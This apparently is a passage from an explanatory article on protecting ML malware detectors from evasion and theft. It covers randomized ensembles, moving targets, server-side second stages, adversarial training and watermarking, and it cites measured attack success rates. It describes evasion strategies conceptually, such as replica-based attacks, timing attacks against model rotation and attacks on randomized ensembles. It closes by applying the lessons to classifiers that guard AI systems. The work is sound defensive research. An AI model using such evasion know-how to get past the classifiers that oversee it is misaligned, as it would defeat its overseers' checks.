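Frequently replacing a detector's parameters may not help much if old evasions still work against the new ones. McFadden and colleagues updated Android malware detectors every month for three years, adding 400 newly labelled apps each time. Their attacker learned a strategy at the start and never changed it. On average, the strategy succeeded 93.9% of the time against detectors without updates and 88.5% of the time against the updated ones.

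The updates were still worthwhile because they nearly doubled the detectors' average F1 score, from 26.7 to 49.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Retraining helps a detector recognise new malware, but it is a poor way to make a stolen copy useless.

*Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) proposes combining the verdicts of a pool of detectors and periodically renewing the whole pool, so that an attacker's knowledge of the parameters goes out of date. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) studied Morphence, a moving target defense that replaces its models after a set number of queries. They sent it the same input up to 10,000 times and noted when the verdict changed, which suggested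 a limit of about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows the limit can finish before the models change, so Rashid and Such recommend changing models at random or on a schedule that users can't influence.

### Choosing a detector at random

Another option is to keep several detectors and pick one independently at random for each scan. Suppose a service has four detectors, and an evader's file passes three of them. The file passes one scan with probability 0.75, and all of ten scans with probability 0.75¹⁰, or about 0.056. In general, a file that passes k of M detectors passes n scans with probability (k/M)ⁿ.

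Early experiments suggested that randomness helps detectors withstand attack. *Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) compared one classifier with a pair that alternated at random. Under attack, the single classifier was right 66.1% of the time and the pair 86.8%. On ordinary data, the pair did slightly worse, at 96.2% compared with 98.4%. Yang (2018), in *Using Randomness to Improve Robustness of Machine-Learning Models Against Evasion Attacks*, added randomness to both the training and the use of a random forest and found that it resisted evasion better on intrusion and spam data. *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (2018) cites a 2014 proof that picking each classifier with equal probability is the best strategy, but notes that the supporting experiments used only two classifiers.

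Whether random choice helps depends on how often the evader must succeed. A program that has to stay hidden on a computer must pass every scan, while someone emailing malware to a company may need only one message to get through. The table gives the probabilities for both cases.

| Detectors passed, out of four | Passes one scan | Passes all ten scans | Passes at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
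| 1 | 0.25 | 0.000001 | 0.944 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.056 | 0.999999 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the service had secretly picked one of the four detectors and kept it, a file that passes only one of them would have a 25% chance of getting through, however often the evader sent it. If the service picks again at random each time, ten attempts raise that chance to 94%. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues found the same effect in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). They tested a defence that adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes a majority vote. When an attacker kept resubmitting the same picture, this defence did worse than a version that reused the same noise every time.

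A service could avoid this by using a secret formula to assign each file to a detector, so that the same file always goes to the same detector. But the evader could change an unimportant byte and get a new assignment.

Random choice doesn't help against a file that passes all four detectors, and evaders can look for these files. Rashid and Such attacked four defences that switch between models, using two sets of Android malware and one of Windows malware. Their attacker trained four types of replica and submitted only malware that fooled at least three of them. Up to 96% of the submissions got past a defence on each Android set, and up to 42% on the Windows set.

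They also submitted successful evasions 100 times each. These passed most of the defences every time. One defence, MTDeep, was supposed to switch between models but always used the same one. StratDef, which used more varied models, did better. In the attacks that relied on replicas, evasions passed it again 95% of the time on one Android set, 65% on the other and 53% on the Windows set. A file that passes 95% of the time has a 60% chance of passing ten scans in a row, compared with 0.2% for one that passes 53% of the time. The tests changed lists of features instead of real files, so an attacker might find some of the evasions hard to build.

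An attacker with several replicas can follow the average of their gradients, as the researchers did with Magika. This often works, but *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) proves that it can miss evasions. Suppose an attacker has to lower one feature by 1 to pass detector A and a different feature by 1 to pass detector B, but can move the input only a total distance of 1. Following the average lowers both features by 0.71, which fools neither detector. Lowering only the first feature fools A, so the file gets through half the time, when A is the detector used.

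Dbouk and Shanbhag built an attack that works through the models one at a time. Earlier researchers had reported that choosing at random between two image classifiers was about 15% more robust than using a single robustly trained one. Against the new attack, the random choice was less robust than the single classifier. A defender who tests random choice only with attacks on the models' average may therefore overestimate its robustness.

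*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) is more favourable, proving that a random choice among classifiers can't be less robust than the weakest of them, so it does no harm if all are equally robust. This is consistent with Dbouk and Shanbhag's finding, since it implies that at least one of the pair was weaker than the single classifier. The proof covers only a single attempt, though, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps trying.

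A service with four detectors could instead run all of them and flag a file if any one does. A file that passes three detectors but not the fourth would always be caught. But if each detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless files, the four together could wrongly flag up to 0.4%, while choosing one at random would keep the rate at 0.1%. Rashid and Such found that this rule was among the hardest to evade but raised far more false alarms than most other defences.

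### A private second stage

A vendor can give customers one detector and keep another on its server. Customers can copy only the first, and the vendor can replace the second without updating any product. Some antivirus products recovered most of their detections once they were online, although updates may have contributed.

The server has to check files that the local detector passes. Apple's second check for NeuralHash would not have done this. Checking every file would be slow and would send the vendor a lot of private data, so the product needs a rule for choosing which files to send.

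If the product sends only borderline files to the server, an evader with a copy of the local detector can keep changing a file until it scores as clearly harmless, and the server will never receive it. A rule based on something the evader can't easily control would work better, such as sending any program that few other customers have. Newly altered malware is rare by definition, but a small company's own software is also rare, so this rule would send that too.

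The second detector also needs different weaknesses from the local model. The Magika results suggest that retraining the local model with a new seed would not be enough. The vendor could use other features, such as what a program does when it runs, or train the second detector for a different purpose. *Phantomware* describes an earlier detector called EXE-scanner, which learns only from malware altered to evade detection and runs alongside existing detectors.

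An evader can still submit files and see the combined verdict, so the server's detector will also reveal information. But the vendor receives every failed attempt, and a customer who disconnects the product to avoid this learns nothing about the server's detector.

### Making evasion difficult even with a copy

All of these defences depend on a secret. The alternative is a detector that is hard to evade even for someone who has a perfect copy. The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the detector and then trains it on the evasions that succeeded. McFadden and colleagues write the aim as

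minimise over φ: average over (x, y) of [ max over x′ in Δ(x) of L(f(x′; φ), y) ]

Here φ stands for the detector's parameters, x is a training file with the true label y, and L is the loss. Δ(x) is the set of altered versions of x that an attacker could make. The developer looks for parameters that keep the loss low even when the attacker picks the most damaging version in that set.

McFadden and colleagues trained a detector to resist evasion over 15 rounds. In each round, they trained a new attacker with full access to the detector and added the evasions it found to the detector's training data. The attacker altered malicious apps by inserting code from harmless ones. After the last round, this type of attacker succeeded 9.9% of the time, and an older type that wasn't used in training succeeded 16.3% of the time. Both had full access, so stealing the detector wouldn't have given them anything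 more.

Adversarial training made the detectors more robust but reduced their ordinary performance. In the first month of testing, their average F1 score was 74.8, compared with 80.4 without adversarial training. The next table shows averages over three years for several ways of maintaining the detectors. The attackers kept the strategies they had learned at the start. One type of attacker had learned with full access, while the other saw only the verdicts of the detector it attacked.

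| Training | F1 score | Attack success, full access (%) | Attack success, verdicts only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9 | 93.9 |
| Ordinary, updated monthly | 49.8 | 98.2 | 88.5 |
| Adversarial, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial, then ordinary monthly updates | 47.9 | 19.4 | 20.6 |
| Adversarial, with new evasions in every update | 49.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

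Ordinary updates gradually undid the adversarial training, while updates that included new evasions preserved it with almost no loss in F1. The defense is weaker than the lowest attack success rates suggest, because a real attacker would adapt.

A more serious weakness is that the developer has to anticipate what attackers will change. McFadden and colleagues also trained detectors using only half of their pieces of harmless code. Attackers succeeded 8.7% of the time when limited to that half, but 91.3% of the time when they had the full set. Similarly, adversarial training helped Magika until attackers changed more bytes than the training had allowed for, and then the attacks almost always succeeded. Allowing for 10 changed bytes lowered its accuracy from 99% to 97%, and allowing for 15 lowered it below 90%.

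Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, found that protection against one attack may be useless against another. Their Windows malware detector turns each file into an image and gets monthly updates. One of the two attacks they used slightly changes every pixel, with full access to the model. The other, MalGuise, alters real programs, with access only to the detector's scores.

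Without adversarial training, the pixel attack always succeeded. The best training against it cut its success rate to as low as 3.2%. MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time without a defence and 5.1% of the time after training against it. But detectors trained against MalGuise still failed every time under the pixel attack, and training against the pixel attack gave no consistent protection from MalGuise. The pixel attack matters less in practice, because the altered image may not correspond to any working program.

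The detector's design seems to have mattered more than its training. On the same set of malware, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against MalConv, an older network that reads a file's raw bytes. Li and colleagues think their image network was harder to fool because it responds to a file's overall structure and largely ignores small local changes. An evader with a copy of the detector would still have to overcome this insensitivity to small changes.

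*Phantomware* trains the detector on a wide variety of synthetic malware to avoid depending on particular attacks. Its generator works on the detector's internal representation of files, so the developer doesn't need to build actual programs. This approach might help with unanticipated changes, where adversarial training does worst.

Developers can also choose features that are hard to change. Adding harmless code to malware is easy, but removing code may break it. In the two-feature detector from earlier, with weights of 2 and −1, an evader can lower the score by adding more of the second feature. If the developer allows no negative weights, adding features never lowers the score, so the evader has to remove something. This rule would have defeated the trick of adding a game's text to fool Cylance. But the detector can no longer lower a file's score for signs that it is harmless, so it will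 probably raise more false alarms or miss more malware.

Rashid and Such's results suggest that limiting the evader's options helps. On the two Android sets, where their attacker could both add and remove features, attacks using replicas succeeded 56% and 50% of the time on average. On the Windows set, where the attacker could only add features, they succeeded 13% of the time on average, though the sets differ in other ways too. The restriction was less effective against an attacker who searched directly on the defences, whose attacks on the Windows set succeeded 69% of the time on average.

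### Proving that someone copied a detector

Watermarking addresses a different problem, a rival who sells a copied model. The owner trains the model to give unusual answers to a secret set of inputs, called triggers. If a suspicious product gives the same answers, it is probably a copy. For example, an owner might train a malware detector to flag 50 odd but harmless files. An unrelated detector would flag very few of them, so a rival's product that flagged 30 would be unlikely to have done so by coincidence.

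Watermarks are awkward for detectors because the planned answers to the trigger files are deliberate mistakes. Harmless files are safer triggers than malware, because training a detector to let certain malware through would give it a blind spot that an evader might find.

A watermark may also disappear when someone trains a replica on the model's answers, since replicas copy a model's mistakes much less reliably than its correct answers. Mei and colleagues try to prevent this by training a simulated replica, measuring how well it reproduces the watermark's planned answers, and adjusting the original so that the next replica reproduces them better. They report that this makes watermarks much easier to detect in stolen models, including after the thief has tried to remove them.

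Watermarks are also practical for models inside apps. Huang and colleagues' *THEMIS* added watermarks to finished models in 81% of 403 Android apps without the original training data.

Dataset inference checks whether a suspicious model is a copy, without the owner having to plant anything in the original. The owner compares how the suspicious model handles the owner's private training examples with how it handles similar examples the owner never used. Like membership inference, this relies on models fitting their training examples better than new ones. A copy may inherit some of that difference, and the owner can measure it over thousands of examples. The method is less reliable for malware detectors, because vendors exchange samples and a rival could have trained on the same files legitimately.

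Neither method prevents copying, and both require access to the suspected copy, which an evader has no reason to release. Even if the police later seized the copy and proved where it came from, the evader would already have used it to avoid detection.

### Secrecy and outside testing

Secrecy does delay attackers. When Gmail used Magika's published parameters, an attacker could prepare files without training a replica or sending a query. With a private version, the attacker has to do more work and is less certain of the result. Publishing a flaw can also help criminals immediately. Cylance's customers had no patch for the first three days after Skylight published its method, which the CERT Coordination Center said even unsophisticated attackers could use.

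Openness lets honest researchers find problems too. Criminals can buy a product and study it in secret, so hiding its weaknesses from researchers mainly means that the vendor learns about fewer of them. Magika's developers had said that it wasn't designed to resist attacks and had invited people to send them examples that fooled it. The research on Magika led directly to the defence that Gmail now uses.

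Outside testing is particularly important for complicated defences. Random ensembles looked strong until Dbouk and Shanbhag found a better way to attack them. Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness makes a defence harder to evaluate, and recommend avoiding it where possible. When they removed the randomness from three published defences, two stayed about as robust. The third's accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%, but cycling through just three fixed noise patterns restored it.

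A vendor can get these benefits without publishing everything, by giving trusted researchers full access, fixing what they find, and then publishing the results. The Magika researchers worked at Google, which made this easier. They got Gmail's permission before testing the live service, helped its engineers deploy the defence, and released the defence's code but not the attack's. CERT also recommends that vendors test their own detectors with publicly available attack tools.

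The evidence so far suggests the following division for a detector that runs on the vendor's servers.

| Information | Suggested treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Usually publish | Attackers can try several designs, and reviewers need to know it |
| Overall detection and false positive rates | Publish | Customers can compare products, and evaders learn little |
| Success rates of attackers with full access | Publish | They show how well the detector would work after a theft |
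| Feature list, parameters and threshold | Keep private | They make an offline search much easier |
| Keys and second-stage detectors | Keep private and replace regularly | Their value depends on secrecy |
| Recent customer files and exceptions for false alarms | Keep private | Outsiders can't easily collect them, and exceptions can reveal ways through |
| Specific evasions, and error rates for each malware family | Share with trusted testers first | They show an evader where to start |
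| The exact alterations used in adversarial training | Share with trusted testers only | An evader would try different ones |

Publishing the architecture is riskier for a small model that accepts feature values directly and returns scores, because an attacker may be able to solve for its parameters. The vendor also has to treat anything inside a product on customers' computers as public, including details it hasn't published.

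A similar division should work for classifiers that guard AI systems. Their owners can publish the kinds of misuse the classifiers cover, how often they are wrong and how well they held up in outside tests. The owners can keep thresholds private, and withhold successful evasions until they have fixed the weaknesses involved.
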